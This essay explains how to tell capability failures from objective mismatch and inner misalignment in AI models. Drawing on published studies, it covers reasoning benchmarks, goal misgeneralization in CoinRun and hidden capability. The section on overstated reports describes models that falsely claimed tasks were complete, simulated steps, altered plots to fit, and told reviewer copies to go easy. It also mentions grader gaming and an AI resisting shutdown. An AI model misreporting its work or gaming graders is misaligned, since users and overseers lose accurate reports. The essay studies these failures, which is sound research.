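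| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues emphasise in their abstract that performance declines when only the numbers change. But GPT-4o's accuracy fell by a tenth of a percentage point with new names and numbers, and o1-mini's rose. In an appendix, the researchers concede that the declines are not statistically significant under the assumptions of some of their critics.

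They also emphasise that scores vary between the 50 sets of questions. But if a model has a chance $p$ of solving each question, its score on a set of 100 will vary by chance with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{100}}.$$

That is 4.1 percentage points for Gemma2-9b-it and 2.2 for GPT-4o. The paper reports spreads of 3.0 and 1.9. The variation means that models solve some templates with one set of numbers and fail them with another, but occasional slips in a sound method would produce it just as well as the pattern matching that the paper suspects. GPT-4's results on Alice's brother swing from nearly 0% to nearly 100% over repeated trials, which is far too large a change for random slips.

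The extra conditions make a problem harder, so the decline there is expected. The failures with irrelevant details are more serious. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and a small Llama model subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. The size of the kiwis doesn't change the calculation, so a model that had understood the problem should have ignored it.

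Some of these questions are less clear. One asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins if the buyer plans to donate 3 of the loaves and 2 of the muffins, and both o1 models compared only the goods that would be left. People who write word problems normally mention details for a reason, so some human readers would also assume that the donations matter. Mirzadeh and colleagues appeal to what one would expect of a pupil who understands mathematics, but checking that expectation would require testing pupils on the same questions. Unclear wording does not explain other errors. When told that prices were 10% lower last year and asked what someone should pay now, o1-preview took 10% off today's prices.

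The researchers then gave models eight solved versions of the same question, all without the irrelevant detail. Some models did no better, which suggests that their problem is more than a misunderstanding of the question. But some weaker models improved a lot, so at least those models had an ability that they failed to use without the examples.

### Puzzles that get longer

A problem can also be made longer without changing its rules. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves. Another was a river crossing, in which actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent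 unless the actor's own agent is there.

In every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them a solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or for a puzzle with checkers didn't help. The researchers conclude that the models have not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

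*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that appeared the same month, argues that the test confused an inability to reason with a limit on how much a model can write, and that some of the puzzles were impossible. (One of its authors credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.) The point about impossible puzzles was correct, because the river crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and the three-person boat that the test used.

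Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles in a later version, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. They defended the main result by showing that the models went wrong before running out of space. With 8 disks, the first illegal or mistaken move came around move 40 of 255, and with 10 disks it usually came within the first 100 of about 1,000. Turning off random sampling in DeepSeek-R1 didn't prevent the collapse and made it come slightly earlier.

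These answers deal with the limit on output, but not with the possibility that a model follows a sound method and occasionally slips. If each move goes wrong with probability $\epsilon$, the chance of a flawless minimum-length solution is $(1-\epsilon)^{2^n-1}$. An error rate of 1% is enough to produce a collapse:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
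| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

A steady error rate would also put the first mistake early in a long solution, which is where the researchers found it. Turning off random sampling doesn't rule out slips, because an imprecise calculation can go wrong in the same way every time. Supplying the algorithm would not help a model that already knew it. The models' collapse on the Tower of Hanoi is therefore weak evidence that they had no general method.

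Slips at a steady rate don't explain all the failures. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12, and models wrote less when the problems became harder. Steady slips explain the river crossing results even less well. Claude almost perfectly solved the Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed the crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few larger crossings in training because examples are rare on the web. If that is right, these models did not have one planning procedure that they could apply to any set of rules, though they may still have had a sound procedure for moving disks.

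### Models of 2026

The newest models tested date from early 2025. No one seems to have published a repeat of any of the three tests with the leading systems of 2026, so it's unknown whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 would still miscount the sisters of Alice's brother or subtract the small kiwis. The older results showed a trend towards greater robustness. For example, o1-preview was about as accurate with two extra conditions as without them.

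The most closely related recent evidence is mixed. Wu and colleagues assembled a set of deliberately hard requests, and distracting numbers still misled Claude Opus 4.7 on many of them, so the weakness that irrelevant details exposed in 2024 probably remains.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rearranges the text of mathematics problems using a rule that the model can reverse. The prompt includes the rule and an instruction to restore the original text first. On one such rule, the small open model Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved none of the problems. On another, a Qwen model wrote 13,000 tokens and solved 1%. But restoring the text is an extra task before the mathematics, so these failures could be the kind that Hu and colleagues found, in which an early step ruins the rest. The results also provide little evidence about the largest models.

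*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that a model worked out the underlying structure of a problem given only as abstract logical formulas, with nothing to say what the symbols stood for. One such structure is the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. A model that depended entirely on familiar wording could not do this. But the paper warns that the formulas keep traces of the family of problems they come from, and that models will get better at recognising those traces. Success would then show skill at identifying known types of problem, which might not extend to new ones.

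### When internal evidence is needed

Behaviour alone can establish that a model is unreliable in a domain. One clear failure shows that it isn't perfectly reliable, and repeated trials show how often it fails. Someone deciding whether to trust its answers may not need to know more than this.

Patterns of failure can also rule out particular mechanisms. Someone who doesn't know 7 + 8 will fail only on the sums that need it. A method that has the same chance of error at each step will fail more often on longer problems, but changing a 3 to a 4 in a short question won't make it fail more often. GPT-4's answers about Alice's brother fit neither pattern, so we can reject both explanations without looking inside the network.

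These answers don't show whether any part of the network computes $M + 1$. The model may never compute it for this question. It may compute it but give more weight to $M$, the number of sisters that the question mentions. Or it may have a mechanism that it uses for questions about girls but not for questions about a brother's sisters. All three possibilities would produce wrong answers to the original question and right answers to the control questions.

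Researchers could test this in a model with public weights. They could train a probe on the question about the total number of girls and use it on the question about the brother. If the probe detected $M + 1$ while the model answered $M$, suppressing whatever favours $M$ should correct the answer. If the probe detected nothing, they could insert activity from a version that the model solves and see which component, if any, restores the calculation with the numbers in the failed question. The two versions would need different numbers, because otherwise the inserted activity might carry the answer across.

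A search that finds no mechanism leaves some doubt, since a probe can miss information in a form its designers didn't expect. The evidence that a mechanism was absent in long multiplication was convincing because probes, changes to the input digits and a comparison with a successful network of the same design all supported that conclusion.

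## Objective mismatch and inner misalignment

A model can fail at a task because it lacks a mechanism the task requires. It can also have the required skill and still do something nobody wanted. Training may have rewarded the wrong thing, or the model may have acquired a goal that differs from the one training rewarded. Most of the terms for distinguishing these two causes come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019).

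"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A route planner that compares thousands of routes by length fits this definition. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching. Whether a neural network is an optimizer therefore depends on how it computes its outputs, and can't be determined from the outputs alone.

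Training is an optimizer because it searches for weights that do well on the training objective. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, its objective can differ from the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, or inner optimizer. An objective mismatch is a gap between what people want and the training objective, and closing it is the outer alignment problem. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the training objective and the inner optimizer's objective.

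Their example of inner misalignment is a network that learns to find its way through mazes and gets a reward for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so the network earns the same reward whether it learns to reach a door or to reach something red. The difference appears only in a maze with blue doors and red objects. A network that reliably goes to the red objects there has kept its skill at solving mazes but uses it for the wrong goal. Similarly, early in the training of Nanda and colleagues' arithmetic network, memorised answers and the clock method fitted the training problems equally well.

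### Goals without search

A network might steer effectively towards a goal without searching for anything. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski (2021) argues that "search" is too vague to mark the boundary, because strategies form a continuum. The right-hand column applies his scale to an invented case, a shop choosing its most profitable price.

| Strategy | How the shop finds its price |
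|---|---|
| Lookup table | It has a stored price for every situation |
| Decision tree | A few yes-or-no questions about season and stock lead to a price |
| Direct solution, as in calculus | A formula gives the best price at once |
| Efficient iteration, such as Newton's method | It improves a first guess in a few calculated steps |
| Heuristic search | It tries promising prices and skips the rest |
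| Brute-force search | It works out the profit at every possible price |

Demski proposes to count all of these as inner optimization if they effectively steer towards an objective. He argues that if two systems are equally effective at causing harm, it makes no difference which of them searches. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that this definition covers any highly competent system. Demski then narrowed it to exclude systems that are completely short-sighted, such as one that answers each question well but doesn't steer the world in any particular direction. He admits he has no precise definition of "completely short-sighted".

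He also considers a different boundary, whether the system represents its goal explicitly, and claims there is little reason to expect systematic misalignment in a system that doesn't. Such a system may learn a bad habit because it worked in training, but nothing connects that habit to any other, so a second bad habit need not lead toward the same outcome. In the door example, a network with a separate rule for each type of junction might go to red objects at some junctions and wander at others. A network that stored "something red" as its target could find new routes to red objects in quite different types of maze.

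If this claim is right, a model made of disconnected heuristics will tend to fail in disconnected ways, and misalignment across many situations requires something like a robust mechanism. Demski doesn't consider the argument conclusive. Simple strategies that involve no search can work in training and still generalise in a harmful direction. A system that doesn't search can also store its goal separately from its knowledge of the world and combine the two.

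*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) gives a definition that is easier to test. A network plans towards an internal goal if it represents outcomes it could influence, represents which actions lead to which outcomes, and consistently uses both to choose actions that it predicts will lead to certain favoured outcomes. Probes can help identify the representations, but showing consistent use also requires interventions. For example, other researchers found a neuron in a game-playing network that responds when an opponent takes the network's flag, which meets only the first part of the definition. Ngo and colleagues say it is an open question how far existing networks meet the full definition.

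### Capability and objective as separate dimensions

Robustness is how well a system keeps working in new situations. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) suggests that it has two dimensions, capability and objective, although people often speak of it as a single quantity. A system in a new situation may break down completely, or it may competently achieve something other than the training objective. Both outcomes score badly, but the competent system could do much more damage, for instance by preventing people from shutting it down. For some systems, becoming confused in unfamiliar situations would therefore be preferable to remaining competent.

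Ngo and colleagues show why the difference matters when fixing a system. Suppose a system plans by predicting the results of its actions and scoring them with a learned measure of reward. Better predictions will usually reduce its failures from incompetence, but if the measure of reward is biased, they will make the system more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

In goal misgeneralization, a model keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. Reaching the coin earned 10 points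 and nothing else earned any, so the training objective was exactly what the researchers wanted. But during training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the network still crossed the levels skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that their network got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. The coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, so a network can get it without seeking it. A simple program that only moved right, at random angles, got it in 55.50% of levels. The trained network's extra 3.6 points may come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin was in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues found that their network missed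 the coin somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see it, so the coin may have slightly influenced their network's behavior.

Further tests examined the network's two outputs, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin did not discernibly change it. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The actor went straight through in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate peaked just before it. The actor had apparently learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, so no single goal explains both. If Demski is right, we should not expect such a network to be misaligned in many different ways, and "move right" is indeed a single habit.

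The network was able to recognise coins and learn to collect them. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, it went for the coin far more often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the network to find them anywhere. But a little variety isn't always enough. In a maze game where the target was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the network stopped relying on the cheese's position.

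Armstrong and colleagues raised the share of coins collected to 71.70%. Their method forms two guesses about the reward from unlabelled test levels, and a person chooses between them. Their paper's full title calls the problem solved, an overstatement, since the network still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The method is proprietary, and two of the five authors, including the first, list a private company, Aligned AI Limited, as their affiliation.

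Two other games from the original study show how the wrong goal can arise. In one, the network earned points by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the network still went out of its way to collect them all, though half were useless. In the other game, the network was trained to find a yellow line, then tested with a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a failure only if the designers cared about shape and not colour, and the training did not distinguish between the two.

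### Telling a goal from a reflex

One can describe any behaviour as the pursuit of some goal. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, even a bottle cap perfectly achieves the goal of behaving like a bottle cap. To make "competently pursues another goal" more than a manner of speaking, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path $\tau$ through an environment. One is an agent that heads for some goal $R$, and the other is a "device" $d$ that reacts to what is in front of it according to fixed rules:

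$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Here $\eta$ is the prior probability of each goal or device. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward is low and $p_{\text{agent}}$ is on average the larger of the two. The tests used artificial paths through a grid. Lower values in the middle columns mean the explanation fits better.

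| Path | $-\log p_{\text{agent}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{device}}$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Finds the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method correctly separates the wandering path from the other three, and the reward then separates the misdirected path from the successful ones. But the researchers built the paths to be clear examples, and they acknowledge that the calculation becomes impractical in large environments.

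Behaviour can also mislead because weak planning can look like a strange goal, and no calculation can separate the two without other information. In the discussion under *2-D Robustness*, a commenter who had worked on robot planning gives the example of a robot whose search is too weak to find a good plan. An observer who assumed that the robot planned perfectly would conclude that it wanted whatever it ended up doing. The commenter suggests experiments with prompting or further training, which could show whether the system does better with help.

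### A three-step test

These distinctions can be combined into a test for behaviour that people didn't want:

1. Does the behaviour score well under the training objective? If so, there is an objective mismatch.
2. If it scores badly, does it competently serve some other goal? If so, there is inner misalignment.
3. If neither is true, it is a capability failure.

Copied spelling mistakes are an example of objective mismatch. According to Demski, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, tended to add more spelling mistakes when its prompt contained some. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that in human writing with several misspellings, the next difficult word is also misspelt 30% of the time. A network that gives the misspelling a probability of 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 on that word, compared with 1.39 for a network that gives it a probability of 0.01. The objective therefore favours copying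 the mistakes, although few users want this. Demski also traces the problem to the objective, and takes the mistakes as a sign that GPT-3 could do better than it showed.

Whether copying mistakes fits a chatbot's training objective depends on which objective one means. Raters would probably disapprove of a chatbot that copied their mistakes, so the behaviour would score badly in training on human feedback. It might be left over from text prediction, in which case one would have to find out whether the later training failed to remove the habit or never covered such prompts.

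The CoinRun network gets through difficult levels to reach the far end, even though running past the coin earns it nothing. This is inner misalignment in the broad sense used here. It is not known whether the network also meets Hubinger and colleagues' narrower definition, which requires an inner optimizer. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their work does not demonstrate one.

A wrong answer to a multiplication problem is usually a capability failure. The wrong digits from Bai and colleagues' small transformer increased its loss, and nobody has suggested a goal that producing them would serve. "Write exactly these digits" doesn't count, because it only lists what the network did. A useful goal has to be shorter than that list and predict behaviour in new cases, as "move right" predicted what would happen at the permeable wall. If a chatbot's raters approved of the same wrong answer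 without checking the arithmetic, the error could be an objective mismatch.

### Reports that overstate success

The test is much harder to apply when a model falsely says it has finished a task. In April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published an essay about this behaviour, based mostly on his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He reports that the models often oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to be done. The problem was worst on large or difficult tasks that a program couldn't easily check. On some types of task, Opus 4.6 cheated in well over half the cases he saw. For instance, when building software attacks for security research, models sometimes simulated most of the steps and presented the result as a complete success.

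Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that its main cause is poor grading during reinforcement learning. According to one reply to his essay, training can favour real success over apparent success only if the grader can tell them apart, and appearing successful is often easier than succeeding. For example, suppose that, of 16 attempts, two succeed, six fail but claim success convincingly, and eight admit failure. If the grader gives 1 to every claim of success and 0 to every admission of failure, the average reward is 0.5. Under the advantage formula used for checkable rewards, real and false successes each get an advantage of 0.5, and honest failures get $-0.5$. Training then reinforces three false claims for every true one, so the diagnosis would be objective mismatch.

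Another commenter built a small training environment in which this happens. A model plays a word game where each pair of words must form a common phrase, and it can fool the grader by insisting that uncommon phrases are common. Models learned to do this, usually without mentioning it in their written reasoning. This shows that a flawed reward can produce such behaviour, but it does not show that a flawed reward produced it in Claude.

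Some of the behavior Greenblatt describes could be due to a lack of ability. Opus 4.6 left tasks badly unfinished less often than Opus 4.5, and he thinks this is mostly because Opus 4.6 can work effectively with more text at once. Some models made false claims, apparently because another model's report had misled them. He says that in many of his examples it isn't clear how much of the problem is alignment and how much is capability, and one reply argues that most of his concerns involve both.

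Inability alone doesn't easily explain other evidence. An employee of an AI company, who otherwise defended current models, wrote that models generally admit mistakes when someone asks directly, and Greenblatt agreed. A model that can do this had the relevant information when it wrote its report. Honest misjudgement should also make models underrate their work about as often as they overrate it, but Greenblatt describes them overrating it far more often. This bias could also come from text prediction, if most reports in the training text announce success. Asking directly doesn't always reveal mistakes, however. Another reply quotes the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz, who found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots match and had altered an uncertainty band to make it look smooth. When he asked Claude to check again for mistakes, it found none.

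Showing inner misalignment would require evidence that a model skilfully seeks the appearance of success even where its training objective penalises this. Greenblatt noticed that when models assigned copies of themselves to review their work, they sometimes gave the copies instructions that led to less critical reviews. He tentatively explains this as a general habit of playing down problems that has spread to a new situation. He attributes most of the behaviour to a jumble of motivations that did well in training, and doesn't think the models have a coherent misaligned goal or sabotage their work intentionally.

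One commenter thinks this understates the case, and that the models simply try as hard as they can to do what training would have rewarded. That would fit both a model whose goal is reward itself and a model whose goal is to produce convincing work, and the two would write the same report whenever the grader is easy to fool. The first model has completely adopted the training objective, so there is no inner misalignment and the fault lies entirely in the objective. The second has a goal of its own that happened to earn reward.

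Researchers could use better graders to separate these explanations. They could train a model on tasks whose true outcome they secretly know, and reward an accurate report of failure more than a false claim of success. If overstatement also disappeared on new tasks, the old rewards probably caused it. If the model continued to overstate and became better at avoiding detection, inner misalignment would be more likely. If the model couldn't distinguish finished from unfinished work even when an accurate answer received the highest reward, the cause would be a missing ability.

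For now, the evidence comes mainly from individual users' experience, and Greenblatt notes that he pushes models closer to their limits than most people do. Both models are also out of date. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on work like his, but thought it very likely to persist on tasks where even experts struggle to judge the result. According to one reply, Anthropic claimed improvements in many of these behaviours when it released Opus 4.7 soon afterwards.

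### Objections to the division

Some researchers think the division into inner and outer problems does more harm than good. Alex Turner's essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) argues against a plan based on this division: write an objective that captures what people want, train a model on it, and make sure the model cares about nothing else. Suppose the aim is an AI that makes diamonds, and a grader scores its plans by how many diamonds they seem likely to produce. A model perfectly aligned with this grader would care about high scores, not diamonds. If it were clever enough, it would look for plans that fool the grader. Turner is 95% confident that objectives of this type will always have such loopholes.

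Turner compares the training objective to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws, even though that isn't the final goal. Turner quotes a similar remark by Ngo, that an objective function is powerful because samples drawn from it shape a system's motivations, not because it defines them. On this view, the internal mechanisms that training produces are what matter, and an objective that perfectly describes human wishes may be neither possible nor necessary.

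He also argues that human values did not arise through inner alignment. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't maximising the reward signals in his brain. By that standard, loyalty and altruism are inner alignment failures, yet they are among the values people would most like an AI to have.

These are strong objections to the plan, but they matter less for diagnosing failures. The three-step test starts from behaviour that people didn't want, so not every departure from the training objective counts as a failure. If raters rewarded overstated reports, a model that stayed honest would be misaligned with its objective, and that would make it a better model. Turner accepts that the inner-outer framing has some uses.

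Ngo (2022), in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, finds the distinction between the two hard to define and offers several framings instead of one. This difficulty does affect diagnosis. One of his framings, which is close to the test, defines inner misalignment as competent but undesirable behaviour that gets a low reward under the original reward function. The researcher Paul Christiano, whom Turner quotes, also doubts that one can generally look at a system and say which part of a problem is inner and which is outer.

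The test is difficult to apply partly because it requires a score for situations that never occurred in training. If Langosco and colleagues had given the 10 points for reaching the far right of the level instead of for the coin, training could have gone exactly the same way, since the coin was always there, and produced the same network. That network would still run past misplaced coins, but this behaviour would now earn full reward, so the diagnosis would change from inner misalignment to objective mismatch. The diagnosis therefore depends on how the reward is defined as well as on the network.

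When a reward is written as a program, one can at least run it on a new situation to see what reward it gives, but often there is no such answer. *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* describes an AI that earns reward for correct answers and kidnaps people to make them ask it easy questions. One could blame the objective for not penalising kidnapping. One could also argue that the fault lies elsewhere, since rewarding correct answers seems a perfectly good objective for a question-answering system.

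The diagnosis is still useful because it predicts which repair will work. Adding a few training levels with misplaced coins largely solves the problem if the reward is for the coin, but changes nothing if the reward is for reaching the far end. In that case, someone has to change the reward.

The two categories also remain useful for describing what can go wrong, even if they don't require separate solutions. A comment in *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* gives the example of AI control, which tries to keep people safe from a misaligned model without first correcting its goals. Control addresses the danger of inner misalignment but does not solve the inner alignment problem.

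## What it shows when further training brings out better answers

When a little further training greatly improves a model's answers, the model may already have had the ability without showing it. A weakness that disappears this easily is unlikely to have come from a missing mechanism. Some researchers have concluded, more worryingly, that a model that has learned more than its answers show may be pursuing an objective of its own.

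### The argument about GPT-3

In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), Demski made this argument about GPT-3. He expected it to copy a prompt's mistakes in reasoning as well as in spelling, and thought it was almost certainly hiding some of its intelligence. To test this, he proposed training one network to predict how many upvotes an answer gets on sites like Stack Exchange, then fine-tuning GPT-3 (training it a little further) to write answers that this network scores highly. The test was a version of a research programme that Ajeya Cotra had proposed for getting more useful answers from such models. Demski expected most people to welcome success, but he would take it as bad news.

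| How well the fine-tuning works | What Demski would infer about GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Barely | It was hiding nothing and was not much like an inner optimizer |
| Moderately well | It had some hidden information |
| Quite well | There is significant evidence of a kind of inner optimizer |
| So well that it converses at a human level or better | It was almost certainly a powerful inner optimizer |

He thinks the most informative result would be answers better than those on the websites, because that would suggest that GPT-3 already knew the better answers before fine-tuning.

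A commenter objected that GPT-3 is a predictor and not an agent: "It's not a spelling mistake, it's a spelling prediction." Training had rewarded GPT-3 for matching the surrounding text, much as a chameleon matches a leaf, and nobody calls camouflage lying. The commenter also suggested asking GPT-3 directly whether a word is spelled correctly, since a truthful answer would leave little deception to worry about.

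Demski replied that calling a system a predictor doesn't settle whether training it to predict gives it goals of its own, which is the question at issue. He is right, since the CoinRun network was trained to collect coins but learned to run to the right. But the objection does show that the spelling mistakes aren't evidence of a further goal, because prediction alone explains them. Demski himself attributed them to an objective mismatch.

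### From hidden knowledge to an inner optimizer

The argument depends on two inferences. The first is that if a model improves a lot after little training, it already had the knowledge. The second, which is much weaker, is that knowledge a model has but doesn't show is evidence of an inner optimizer.

Demski gives a counterexample, which he credits to Cotra. A network trained to sort photographs into categories has more information about images than it outputs. To tell two dog breeds apart, it may have to represent the shape of an ear, but it outputs only the name of the breed. Nobody takes this as a sign that the network is pursuing a goal. He also mentions AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, which must represent a great deal about a position that it never outputs.

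A text predictor has a particular reason to hold unused knowledge, because it has to imitate many kinds of writer. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that careful writers misspell a certain word 1% of the time and careless writers 40% of the time. A good predictor estimates which kind of writer produced the prompt and mixes the two rates:

$$P(\text{misspelt}) = 0.40 \times P(\text{careless}) + 0.01 \times P(\text{careful}).$$

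After a prompt full of mistakes, the network might assign a 90% probability to the writer being careless, and it would then misspell the word 36% of the time. If fine-tuning reduces that probability to 1%, the misspelling rate falls to 1.4%. Only the estimate of whether the writer is careless has changed, and the network has not learned any spelling. Neither version needs to search for anything or have a goal beyond prediction.

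A network doesn't need an optimizer even to give better answers than those in its training text. Suppose 60% of the people who answer a certain question online get it right. A network that has learned how common each answer is will be right 60% of the time if it answers like a randomly chosen person. If fine-tuning teaches it to give the most common answer instead, it will be right every time.

Success in Demski's test would therefore be good evidence of hidden knowledge but very little evidence about goals. He partly anticipates this, writing that hidden information doesn't in itself imply inner optimization and that he has no idea whether GPT-3 searches internally. Yet he calls GPT-3 a misaligned inner optimizer because he thinks an aligned system would hide nothing. Calling it an optimizer adds nothing to the explanation, because the mismatch between imitation and usefulness already accounts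 for the behaviour.

A model could in principle also underperform on purpose, for instance to influence how people train or use it. Showing this would require evidence that it does worse specifically when that serves such an aim.

### Prompts, feedback and InstructGPT

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth had considered the same gap in a 2020 essay, but as a practical problem. At the time, people got GPT-3 to do things mainly by writing clever prompts, often with a few solved examples to show what they wanted. He separated two reasons why this might fail. GPT-3 might lack capability, which he defined as how closely its text matched realistic human writing. It might also be misaligned with the user's purpose, if human writing that began with the user's prompt was unlikely to contain what the user wanted. For example, if a prompt consists of one quiz question, a realistic continuation may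 be another quiz question and not an answer.

Wentworth expected capability to remain the main limit for a while, because developers could improve it simply by making models larger. Alignment would then become the main limit, and would be hardest to solve where a model could do something no human can, since no human writing would contain the desired result. One commenter asked why a system that mimics humans should ever exceed them. Wentworth answered that it could at least combine the skills of many people, such as by translating between more languages than any one person speaks.

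Another worry in the discussion was that "alignment problem" could come to mean any difference between a system and an ideal one. Wentworth's reply offers a useful test, which is that a failure is not an alignment failure if a better general-purpose predictor would remove it. By this test, wrong products of long numbers are a capability problem, because a better predictor of correct text would get them right. A better predictor would copy spelling mistakes more faithfully, so those count as an alignment problem.

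OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained on computer code, reported that Codex wrote worse code than it could otherwise write when the prompt contained subtle bugs, even if the prompt also included an instruction to write correct code. The difference grew with the size of the model.

The same commenter who worried about the term thought OpenAI could get far more out of GPT-3 by collecting feedback from users than anyone could by adjusting prompts. OpenAI did something similar with InstructGPT, which it released in January 2022. It trained GPT-3 on answers people had written, then on people's rankings of the model's answers. Fortune (2022), reporting on the release, wrote that OpenAI already had an alignment problem with its only commercial product.

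Published comparisons came close to Demski's experiment. People preferred the full-sized InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and still preferred them 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included good examples. Prompting could therefore recover some of the improvement without further training. InstructGPT also followed some instructions in other languages and about computer code, although such instructions were rare in its further training. It must have learned most of what it needed for them from its original training text.

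On Demski's scale this looks like a result between "moderately well" and "quite well". But the scale is based on the assumption that better answers reveal knowledge, and people's preferences also depend on other things. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-weight GPT-3. The smaller model is very unlikely to have contained more knowledge than one over a hundred times its size. It was better at doing what people asked, which evidently mattered more to them than the larger model's extra knowledge. InstructGPT also differed from Demski's proposal because it was trained on answers that people had written, so some of the improvement may be imitation.

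### Does reinforcement learning create abilities or reveal them?

The same question returned when developers began training models with rewards that a program can check. DeepSeek-R1 and similar models became much better at mathematics and programming, and many researchers believed the models had discovered new ways of reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing trained models with their base models, the same models before reinforcement learning.

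They gave each model many attempts at every problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Measuring it with exactly $k$ attempts would be unreliable, so one makes a larger number $n$ of attempts, counts the $c$ that succeed, and calculates how often a random group of $k$ would include a success:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

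A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts does very poorly at pass@1, which measures success on a single attempt, but has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning creates abilities, the trained model should stay ahead however many attempts both models get, but the base model should catch up if training only makes existing successes more frequent.

In most of the comparisons, the base model caught up. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. The table shows results from one training run of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 2,000 competition problems.

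| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After further training, the model's accuracy in a single attempt rose steeply, but the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts fell slightly. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics contest, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and the model it started from could also solve 19 of them.

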